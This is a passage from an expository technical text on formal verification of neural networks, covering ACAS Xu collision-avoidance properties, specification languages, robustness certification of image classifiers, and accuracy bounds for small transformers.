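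These constraints are all linear except the ReLUs, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, efficiently decides whether a set of linear constraints can be satisfied. A ReLU with input $u$ and output $h$ is either active, with $u \ge 0$ and $h = u$, or inactive, with $u \le 0$ and $h = 0$. Each state is linear, so a solver could run simplex once for every combination of states, but 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

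A network with two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. It computes $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 1)$, and its output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. Suppose an engineer claims that $y > 0.1$ whenever $0.5 \le x \le 2$. The solver looks for an $x$ in that range with $y \le 0.1$:

1. The input of the first ReLU is at least 0.5, so that ReLU is always active and $h_1 = x$. It needs no case split.
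2. The input of the second ReLU lies between $-0.5$ and 1, so the solver considers both states.
3. If the second ReLU is inactive, then $x \le 1$ and $y = x$. But $x$ is at least 0.5, which contradicts $y \le 0.1$.
4. If it is active, then $x \ge 1$ and $y = x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$. This is at most 0.1 when $x \ge 1.9$, so $x = 1.9$ is a counterexample.

If the claim covered only $0.5 \le x \le 1.8$, step 4 would also end in a contradiction, and the two contradictions would prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

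Reluplex saves time by postponing the splits. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate numbers, lets them be temporarily inconsistent, and then adjusts them to match. In the example, it might start from $x = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 0.7$, which gives $y = 0.1$, but $h_2$ should be 0.5. Raising $x$ to 1.7 makes the ReLU correct but raises $y$ to 0.3. Bringing $y$ back to 0.1 requires $h_2 = 0.8$, which breaks the ReLU again. Further repairs move $x$ to 1.8, then 1.85, getting closer to 1.9 without reaching it. Reluplex therefore splits once it has repaired the same ReLU five times, and with the ReLU fixed as active, simplex finds $x = 1.9$ directly.

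On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver often had to split only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs. The bounds it derived fixed the rest, as in the first step of the example. Its worst case is still exponential, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
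| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is not the worst advisory | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Holds for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | Holds for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Holds for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Holds for 1 | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout | – |
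| 8 | Intruder behind, previous advisory "weak left": repeat it or "clear" | Fails for 1 | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Holds for 1 | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | Holds for 1 | 5.5 |

The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was badly chosen, because its counterexamples showed behaviour that Katz and colleagues decided was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away.

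The proofs depend on arithmetic that the solver, Reluplex, rounds to save time. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

### Where the properties came from and how much they cover

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the properties. The properties are for situations where the right advice is obvious, which make up a small part of the input space. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the full five-input range given in property 7. Property 1 covers more, about one five-thousandth, but it only limits a score and doesn't determine which advisory is chosen. Property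 7 covers every input of one network, but it is the one property that Reluplex could not decide.

Volume is a crude measure, since a tiny region can contain the most dangerous encounters. But no property covers the ordinary hard cases, such as two aircraft on crossing paths at a moderate distance, where the choice between turning left and right depends on the details. Each property also concerns a single decision. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network advises a turn at that moment, but not that it advised one early enough to avoid a collision.

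The lookup table offers a fuller specification. Engineers could require each network to choose the same advisory as the table at every entry, and a program could check this entry by entry. The table would then be a reference implementation, like the single-device model in a distributed training run. But it defines nothing between its entries unless someone adds a rule for interpolation, and Katz and colleagues report that the networks sometimes outperform it because they are continuous. Its advice is also only as good as the encounter model and risk weighting used in the optimisation.

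Agreement with the table would also not prove that aircraft following the advice stay apart, which is the system-level requirement. That proof requires equations for how the aircraft move. Researchers run a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, for such problems. Sasaki and colleagues contrast its closed-loop systems, in which a network steers something that moves, with specifications of a network alone.

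### From metres to network inputs

The ACAS Xu properties are in feet and radians, but networks usually learn best from inputs scaled to a small range. Someone must therefore convert each property to the scaled units before a solver can use it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, point out that engineers have no practical way to connect a proof about the scaled network to a proof about the system around it, a problem they call the embedding gap.

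Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, and a network adjusts the car's sideways velocity $c$ using the current sensor reading $x$ and the previous reading $p$, both in metres from the centre. The system-level requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, a proof assistant, for any controller that satisfies

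$$|x| \le 3.25 \ \wedge\ |p| \le 3.25 \ \Rightarrow\ |c + 2x - p| < 1.25.$$

The network receives $x$ and $p$ rescaled as $s = (x+4)/8$ and $r = (p+4)/8$, which map readings between $-4$ and 4 to the range from 0 to 1. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and $-3.25$ becomes 0.09375. Substituting $x = 8s - 4$ and $p = 8r - 4$ turns $c + 2x - p$ into $c + 16s - 8r - 4$. A counterexample is a pair $s, r$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which $c + 16s - 8r$ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. If an engineer makes a mistake in this conversion, the solver may correctly prove a property that doesn't correspond to the situation on the road. An engineer can convert two inputs by hand, but some networks have tens of thousands.

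Vehicle, a specification language and compiler, does the conversion automatically. The engineer writes the property once, in metres. The compiler turns it into a loss function for training the network to satisfy it, queries for the solver Marabou, and Agda code for the proof about the whole car. It also converts any counterexample back into metres.

Agda accepts Vehicle's record that Marabou succeeded, without checking Marabou's reasoning. The record comes with a fingerprint of the network file, so retraining the network invalidates the proof. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations into solver queries and loss functions are sound, but they did not prove this for the export to Agda. The proof therefore relies on Marabou and that export being correct, and on the assumption that the network computes with real numbers. Vehicle is also limited to properties that Marabou can handle.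 The constraints must be linear, and a property may not mix "for every" with "there exists".

### What a VNN-LIB query can express

Most solvers read properties in a shared language called VNN-LIB and networks in the ONNX file format. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so its author has to negate the property. For the two-ReLU network, the query in version 1.0 is three lines long:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.5))
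(assert (<= X0 2.0))
(assert (<= Y0 0.1))
```

VNN-LIB 1.0 can express the ACAS Xu properties but not much beyond properties of that form. It cannot refer to two networks, or to two runs of one network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 also had no formal syntax or semantics, so solvers adopted incompatible variants. Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 on vnn-list, a mailing list for the field.

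| What an engineer may want to state | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of two runs of one network | Only after merging two copies into one file | Yes |
| A limit on a value inside the network | No | Yes |
| Which kind of numbers the solver should assume | No | Yes |
| A condition that uses sines or cosines | No | No |
| "For every intruder position there is a speed at which ..." | No | No |
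| The scaling from feet or metres to inputs | No | No |

People have worked around these limits by changing the network. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark for electrical power systems whose requirements involve sines and cosines. The benchmark includes those calculations in the network as extra layers. The solver therefore verifies a different file from the one in use, and engineers also have to trust the extra layers.

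The last row of the table matters most for physical requirements. In both versions, the variables stand for the numbers that enter the ONNX file. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems scale their inputs at run time, outside that file. The platform, like Vehicle, has a higher-level language for writing the complete property, and translates it for nine existing verification tools.

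### Monotonicity: comparing two runs

The loan network from the list of properties at the start is a case where an engineer needs to compare two runs. If $f(x)$ is the score of applicant $x$, monotonicity in income means that

$$\forall x, x'.\ \ \Big(x_{\text{income}} \le x'_{\text{income}} \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i \ne \text{income}} x_i = x'_i\Big) \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) \le f(x').$$

The two-ReLU network violates this. If $x$ is an applicant's scaled income, an income of 1 gets a score of 1 and an income of 2 gets a score of 0. To search for such a pair, a solver needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the engineer declares the second copy equal to the first, so the solver can reuse deductions about one copy for the other.

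Unlike most of the ACAS Xu properties, monotonicity covers the whole input space. It covers it thinly, because it doesn't determine any particular score.

### Physical rules for earthquake damage

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, combined monotonicity with rules like those for ACAS Xu. Lateral spreading occurs when an earthquake liquefies the soil and the ground slides towards a riverbank or another open face, which damages foundations and buried pipes. Kumar trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where it happens. The inputs are the depth of the groundwater $g$ in metres, the distance to the nearest open face $\ell$ in kilometres, the slope $s$ in per cent, and the peak ground acceleration $p$, a measure of shaking, as a multiple of gravity.

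A model predicts spreading when its score $f$ is positive. Kumar wrote four rules:

- **Deep groundwater**: if $g > 5$, then $f \le 0$.
- **Shaking**: raising $p$ with everything else fixed never lowers $f$.
- **Distance**: if $\ell > 2.5$ and $p < 0.35$, then $f \le 0$.
- **Flat ground**: the same as the distance rule, but only where $s < 0.1$.

The shaking rule comes from soil dynamics. The thresholds in the other rules are judgements based on earlier studies and the Christchurch data, and Kumar advises engineers to recalibrate them for other places.

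The models are collections of decision trees, which are easier to encode than ReLU networks. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as $p < 0.42$, and ends at a fixed number, and the model adds up these numbers. Kumar's small example has two trees. For groundwater deeper than 5 metres, the first gives 0.05 if the shaking is strong and $-0.1$ otherwise. The second gives 0.2 within a kilometre of an open face and $-0.3$ farther away. A site with strong shaking within a kilometre of a riverbank scores $0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25$, which is positive, so the model breaks the groundwater rule there. The solver Z3 does the same check for 100 trees, usually in under five seconds per rule.

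Kumar checked two kinds of model, XGBoost and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). XGBoost sums the outputs of many trees, which can mix all four inputs. An EBM sums a separate curve for each input and a term for each pair of inputs. Some versions had monotone constraints, which allow the score to move in only one direction as a chosen input increases.

| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
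|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | fails | holds | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | fails | holds | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, all four inputs constrained | fails | holds | holds | holds | 67.2% |

In the unconstrained XGBoost model, increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 can lower the score. The last model breaks the groundwater rule only narrowly, with a 50.3 per cent probability of spreading at a depth of 5.003 metres. Monotone constraints can't guarantee that rule because they control which way the score moves, not whether it is above zero.

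The constraints lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points in both families. That is a heavy loss, because a model that always predicts "no spreading" would satisfy all four rules and be right at about 58 per cent of the sites. However, the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so some of the lost accuracy may come from local patterns that would not recur in another earthquake. This dataset can't show how much.

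The study also shows how much a model's structure affects how long a proof takes. Checking the shaking rule on two copies of the constrained XGBoost model took 480 seconds. The model adds up the outputs of its trees, so if no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum can't fall either. Checking the 100 trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total.

### Solvers in 2025

Solvers for neural networks have improved much since Reluplex, whose original runs took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. In 2025, VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, gave each tool 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems in its ACAS Xu benchmark. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It settled 2,575 problems across the 16 regular benchmarks, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled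 the next competition for July 2026.

The best tools now compute bounds on the output instead of solving for exact values, and they run much of the computation on GPUs. For the two-ReLU network with $0 \le x \le 2$, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives output bounds of $-2$ and 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. If the bounds are too loose to decide a property, the tool splits the problem, for example at $x = 1$. On each side, the output is a single linear expression, $x$ or $2 - x$, and the bounds are exact.

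An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, whereas the largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since one benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

The solvers are part of the trusted base, and some return incorrect results. Kaulen and colleagues recorded 62 incorrect or unsupported results in the regular benchmarks, 55 of them from SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and has no soundness guarantee. The winning solver had none. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the two rounded differently. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of incorrect results rose to 495. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a solver reports that a property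 holds.

Many of the larger networks in the competition are image classifiers, and the usual property for them is local robustness, which compares a network's outputs for nearly identical images. Alberti and colleagues say the field focuses on local robustness because stronger properties are difficult to write for images and text.

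## Image classification: a learned function whose task has no formal definition

Nobody can write down which grids of pixels contain a car, so researchers usually verify a property that doesn't need such a definition. They take one image with a known label and try to prove that the network's answer stays right however the pixels change, as long as each changes only slightly. This property is local robustness. For a network $f$ that gives each class a score, an image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, and a radius $\varepsilon$, the requirement is

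$$\forall x.\ \ \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_j f_j(x) = y_0.$$

Here $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel value, and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An image within the radius that gets a different answer is an adversarial example. Some definitions replace $y_0$ with the network's own answer at $x_0$. These definitions need no label, but a network that is consistently wrong around $x_0$ can satisfy them.

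### The largest safe change to two pixels

Suppose a camera has two pixels, and a linear classifier outputs "car" when the score $s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$ is positive. The image $(0.8, 0.4)$ has a score of $2.4 - 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.1$, which is its margin. An attacker lowers the score fastest by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. If both change by $\varepsilon$, the score falls by $3\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, so the output stays "car" as long as each pixel changes by less than $1.1/5 = 0.22$. At exactly 0.22, the image is $(0.58, 0.62)$ and the score is 0.

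For any linear classifier with weights $w_i$, the same reasoning gives the limit

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{s(x_0)}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The sum of the weights' sizes grows with the number of pixels. For a colour image with 1.8 million values, weights of size 0.001 would add up to 1,800. A margin of 1.1 would then allow a change of about 0.0006 per value, less than a sixth of one step. Even in a linear model, many invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

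### Bounds through a deep network

The ReLUs in a deep network switch on and off as the pixels change, so no single set of weights applies to the whole neighbourhood. Interval bound propagation instead computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs of a linear layer lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $W$ holds the weights, $|W|$ their absolute values and $b$ the offsets. This applies the two-pixel calculation to every neuron at once. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with 0.

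The computed ranges always contain every possible value, but they are often too wide. Take the image $(0.8, 0.4)$ again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a layer that computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$. Then $a$ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.6, so the ReLUs change nothing. Suppose the network answers "car" when $a + b > 1.3$. Adding the ranges gives 1.2 to 2.0, which doesn't prove that the answer stays "car". But $a + b$ equals $2x_1$, which lies between 1.4 and 1.8, so the answer does stay "car". The sum of the ranges is too wide because $a$ is lowest when $x_2$ is low and $b$ is lowest when $x_2$ is high, and the separate ranges don't record this.

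This loss compounds with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in networks that classify digits. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six. CROWN, the method behind the solver that won the 2025 competition, keeps each bound as a linear expression in the original pixels, so $x_2$ cancels. It still has to approximate a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. If the input $z$ lies between $-1$ and 1, CROWN's upper bound is the line $(z+1)/2$, which is 0.5 too high at $z = 0$. When the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, the solver splits the problem into cases by whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, as it does for collision-avoidance networks.

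Engineers can also train a network to be easy to verify, by computing the training loss from the worst case that the bounds allow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods of this kind. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a solver also proves local robustness. Each row shows one of their stronger results:

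| Test images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers followed common practice in the field and tuned the methods on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse. They also found that progress at larger radii has stalled, and that the original interval method from 2019 is still competitive there. Ordinary training gives far higher clean accuracy, so a developer who wants provability must currently accept many more wrong answers.

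Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof of a property for a photograph classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights. The solver needed more than 4 gigabytes for the adjustable slopes in its bounds, so dividing the weights between two GPUs saved nothing.

### What a certified neighbourhood leaves out

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification", because labelled images and their neighbourhoods are the only statement of correct behaviour. A wrong label therefore makes the specification wrong. If an annotator labels a 1 as a 7, local robustness requires the answer "7" for every image in its neighbourhood. Geng and colleagues found doubtful labels in MNIST, including digits that look the same to a person but have different labels.

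The neighbourhoods are also small compared with the distances between real images. In one example, the training image most similar to a test image of a 1 was 0.5294 away from it, so some pixel differed by more than half of the full range. But the network classified an adversarial example only 0.2 away from that training image as an 8. A solver can therefore certify only a neighbourhood smaller than 0.2 around the training image, and the test image lies far outside it. This example was typical. Even the two most similar images of the same digit were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 solver competition. Certifying neighbourhoods of that size around all the training images would have covered none of the test images.

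Certified accuracy avoids this problem for test images by placing a neighbourhood around each one, but the next image from a car's camera will be outside those neighbourhoods too. A car could run the solver on every new image if the solver were fast enough. But new images have no labels, so the solver could only prove that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is right.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Turning a camera slightly changes almost every pixel but leaves the scene the same, while a small change in pixels can alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then attacked a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a radius of 0.4. They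 altered test images within that radius, aiming to make people see a different digit. When they made the changes by hand, people saw a different digit in 88 per cent of the new images, and the classifier's labels matched people's on only 12 per cent. With automatic changes, the labels matched on 60 per cent.

The proofs correctly guaranteed that this classifier would give the original answer throughout each neighbourhood. Some neighbourhoods included images that had become a different digit, so the classifier was provably wrong on those images. At a radius that large, the specification contradicts the task. The conflict is much less serious for photographs, where the certified radii are a few steps out of 255 and a person can hardly see the change. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in photographs once researchers can certify larger radii.

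Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as classifying the images. If every image were closer, under such a measure, to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, anyone could build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

### Specifications from the network's own neurons

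Geng and colleagues propose to describe a class by what happens inside the network. A neuron activation pattern is a pair of sets: neurons that must be active, meaning that their output is positive, and neurons that must be inactive. Each class gets a pattern from its training images and a threshold $\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 0.99$ and there are 1,000 training images of a 1. A neuron that is active for at least 990 of them joins the active set, and a neuron that is active for at most 10 joins the inactive set. The pattern ignores all other neurons. If $P_1$ is the resulting pattern for the digit 1, the specification is

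$$\forall x.\ \ x \text{ follows } P_1 \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_j f_j(x) = 1.$$

The specification doesn't use distance, so it covers every image that follows the activation pattern, however far that image is from the training data. A solver can check it easily because it doesn't have to split cases on the ReLUs that the pattern fixes.

The solver Marabou proved this specification for the digit 1 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84 per cent) follow the pattern, and no test image of another digit does. The digit 1 is the easiest case. Summing the researchers' counts for all ten digits, 78 per cent of test images follow the pattern for their own label, and 24 in 10,000 follow the pattern for another. The researchers also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

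The results depend heavily on the threshold $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, 1,124 of the test images of a 1 follow the pattern, but so do 8 images with other labels, and the researchers could construct images that follow any two patterns at once. At $\delta = 0.9$, only 126 of the test images of a 1 follow the pattern. The method was weaker on CIFAR-10 photographs. By considering only images that follow the pattern, the researchers could use a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual one, but the proof succeeded for only three of seven images and ruled out just one wrong class for each.

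The main objection is that this takes the specification from the model it is supposed to check. If a car detector has learned to treat wet asphalt as a sign of a car, the neurons that respond to wet asphalt may become part of the pattern for "car", and the proof will still succeed. The proof shows that certain internal states always lead to a certain answer, but not that those states occur only when a car is present. The evidence for that comes from counting test images, which is ordinary testing. Retraining also changes the pattern, so two networks for the same task get different specifications. Geng and colleagues chose this approach because they consider writing a proper specification on pixels no easier than programming a solution to the task directly. They call their pattern a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST, but it is more accurately a definition of what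 one network treats as a 1.

People can instead supply part of the meaning by labelling images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined an Audi network that reads camera images and suggests where a car should go next. They wanted to verify that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. To define "the road bends right", they trained a small classifier on human-labelled images, using the activity of the network's last layers as its input. They could then prove the requirement, provided that the small classifier is right about every image and the activity of the last layers stays within the range seen in training. A run-time monitor can check the second condition. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight on such a road. For some other properties, such as whether there is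 traffic in the next lane, the small classifier did little better than chance because the last layers no longer contained the information.

### Why strict global robustness is impossible

Local robustness applies to chosen images, so an obvious extension is to require it everywhere. Writing $\mathrm{class}(x)$ for the network's answer, strict global robustness is

$$\forall x, x'.\ \ \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x').$$

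If the input space is connected, a classifier can satisfy this requirement only by giving every image the same answer. An image classified as "car" can be blended in small steps into one classified as "no car". With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 steps are enough to keep each pixel's change per step within $\varepsilon$. The answer must change between two neighbouring images in this sequence, and those two images violate the requirement. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only means more steps. The argument would fail if the permitted images formed separate groups more than $\varepsilon$ apart, but nobody can describe such groups for photographs.

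Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give an example of a classifier that takes one number as input. A standard tool trained it on five points, and it learned to answer 1 when the input is at least about 0.6946. It classifies all five points correctly, but at the training point 0.7 it is robust only up to a radius of about 0.005, and it is even less robust at inputs closer to the threshold. They conclude that certifying robustness at selected points can't show that a classifier is robust in general. Requiring robustness at every input would rule out even a perfect car detector, since its answer must change somewhere.

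Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that for any classifier of $n$ by $n$ images, in every class except one, an attacker can change the answer for nearly all images by altering a number of pixels proportional to $n$, out of $n^2$. But "nearly all" is counted over every possible grid of pixels, and most grids are noise, so we can infer little from the theorem about photographs.

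Researchers have responded by weakening the definition. Each version below applies to any two images within $\varepsilon$ of each other:

| Relaxed version | Requirement | Trivial way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided confidence | If the network is confident about one image, both get the same class | Never be confident |
| Two-sided confidence | If it is confident about both, both get the same class | Never be confident |
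| Abstention | The two never get different classes, but either may get "cannot certify" | Always abstain |
| Targeted | A dog may become a cat, but not a truck | Never answer "truck" |
| Bounded change | A chosen output changes by at most $\delta$ | Always give the same output |

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) introduced the two-sided version because the one-sided version rejected networks that seemed safe. Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95 per cent confidence and, after a small change to the image, as a cat with 60 per cent confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, this violates the one-sided version but not the two-sided one. The weaker two-sided version is enough if the system passes uncertain images to a person. However, the confidence is the network's own estimate, so a network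 can satisfy both versions and still give wrong answers with high confidence over a large region.

The abstention version comes from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which also points out the trivial solution. The targeted version comes from *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024). The bounded-change version suits controllers, whose output is a number such as a steering angle. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a solver for the bounded-change version on 817 problems, including ones about collision avoidance and traffic signs.

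Like monotonicity, all these versions compare two runs of the network, so they are harder to verify than local robustness. Earlier work on the confidence-based versions could handle networks with 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues tracked the difference between the two runs directly and handled networks with 500 ReLUs and inputs of 561 numbers, but a single camera image has thousands of times as many numbers.

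### Scenes instead of pixels

Semantic robustness replaces distance between images with similarity between scenes. It needs a renderer or simulator $g$ that turns a description $s$ of a scene into an image. The description might list the position of each pedestrian, the weather and the angle of the camera. If $s \sim s'$ means that two scenes differ only in ways that should not affect the answer, the requirement is

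$$\forall s, s'.\ \ s \sim s' \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(g(s)) = \mathrm{class}(g(s')).$$

This can cover a turned camera or a change from sun to rain, which are changes too large for a small pixel radius to cover. But without $g$, nobody can formally define which images show the same scene.

A simulator makes a stronger specification possible, because the description already contains the right answer. In CAMUS, Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to fill in the two question marks in their incomplete specification for avoiding pedestrians. The set of inputs becomes every image that the simulator can produce, and the property can refer to the pedestrians listed in $s$. For a perception network $p$, they write

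$$\forall s.\ \ p(g(s)) = s,$$

so the network must recover the description from the image. In practice, it can recover just the relevant parts, within a tolerance. A separate program then decides how to drive, and engineers can verify it on scene descriptions without considering pixels.

The experiment used black-and-white images of up to 7 by 7 pixels, where each white pixel was an obstacle. The network had to report a danger whenever an obstacle was in the lower half. The solver Z3 proved that it never missed one, in 0.04 seconds for 3 by 3 images, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. The other three solvers all ran out of time on the largest size after an hour. By the researchers' count, there were only 19,650 possible images of that size, few enough to run the network on every one. The example also avoids the difficulty of formally defining an obstacle, since any white pixel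 counts as one.

For real driving, $g$ would be a full simulator with perhaps millions of parameters, and someone would have to translate at least part of it into logic. The simulator would also become part of the trusted base. The specification would define a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when its list of pedestrians is not empty, so the proof would not apply to people who look different from the simulated ones. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore require the images to be realistic and varied enough, but nobody has formally defined either requirement.

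Recent work often uses generative models to produce more realistic images. *SeFaR* (2026) describes simulators as good for formal reasoning about scenes but limited by their realism and by the parameters they offer. Generative models avoid some of these limits, but nothing guarantees that an edited image still shows the same thing, so a person has to check. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to create image sequences in which one feature changes gradually, such as a samosa's shape going from triangular to round. The edits must not turn the samosa into another food or add artefacts, and the paper treats producing a fully controlled set of such images as an unsolved problem.

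### The case for a necessary condition

A detector that always answers "no car" is perfectly robust, so robustness is not sufficient for correctness. It is still necessary if the radius is small enough that the right answer can't change within it. If a change too small to see alters the network's answer for a correctly classified photograph, engineers can tell that the new answer is wrong without formally defining a car. The solver's counterexample is a concrete image that they can inspect and add to the training data.

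The trivial solutions matter less when robustness is combined with labels. A classifier that always predicts the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, because each label applies to a tenth of the test images. Certified accuracy is therefore more informative than robustness alone, although it applies only to the test images and their neighbourhoods.

Proof has a clear advantage over testing when someone is trying to fool the network. An attack program that finds no adversarial example may have missed one, whereas a proof covers every change within the radius. But an attacker can go outside the radius, for example by putting a sticker on a car, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

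Even Izza and Marques-Silva, who consider robustness certification futile, value the solvers for explaining a classifier's answers. An engineer can fix some pixels of an image and use a solver to check whether any change to the others would alter the answer. If none would, the fixed pixels are enough to explain it. If the answer is "car" but those pixels show only the road, the engineer has found a fault that test accuracy would not reveal.

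## Small transformers: proving a bound on accuracy

Language models are transformers, networks that read a list of tokens and pass information between positions in the list. They are hard to verify because they are very large and because nobody can formally define a good piece of text. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem by training small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. The correct answer to this task is easy to define, so they could study how difficult the proof itself is.

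### Accuracy over every possible list

Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one layer and 8,320 weights, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points.

The obvious specification is that the model answers every list correctly, but for a typical model that is false. The models are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers among the $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible lists. Gross and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound $b$ on accuracy:

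$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim U}\big[\mathbf{1}[M(t) = \max(t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4)]\big] \ge b.$$

Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over lists $t$, $M(t)$ is the model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This specification covers every input, and one line of code computes the right answers, whereas certified accuracy for image classifiers depends on which test images somebody collected and labelled. The specification is still weaker than a requirement on each list, because a bound of 95 per cent allows about 839,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them.

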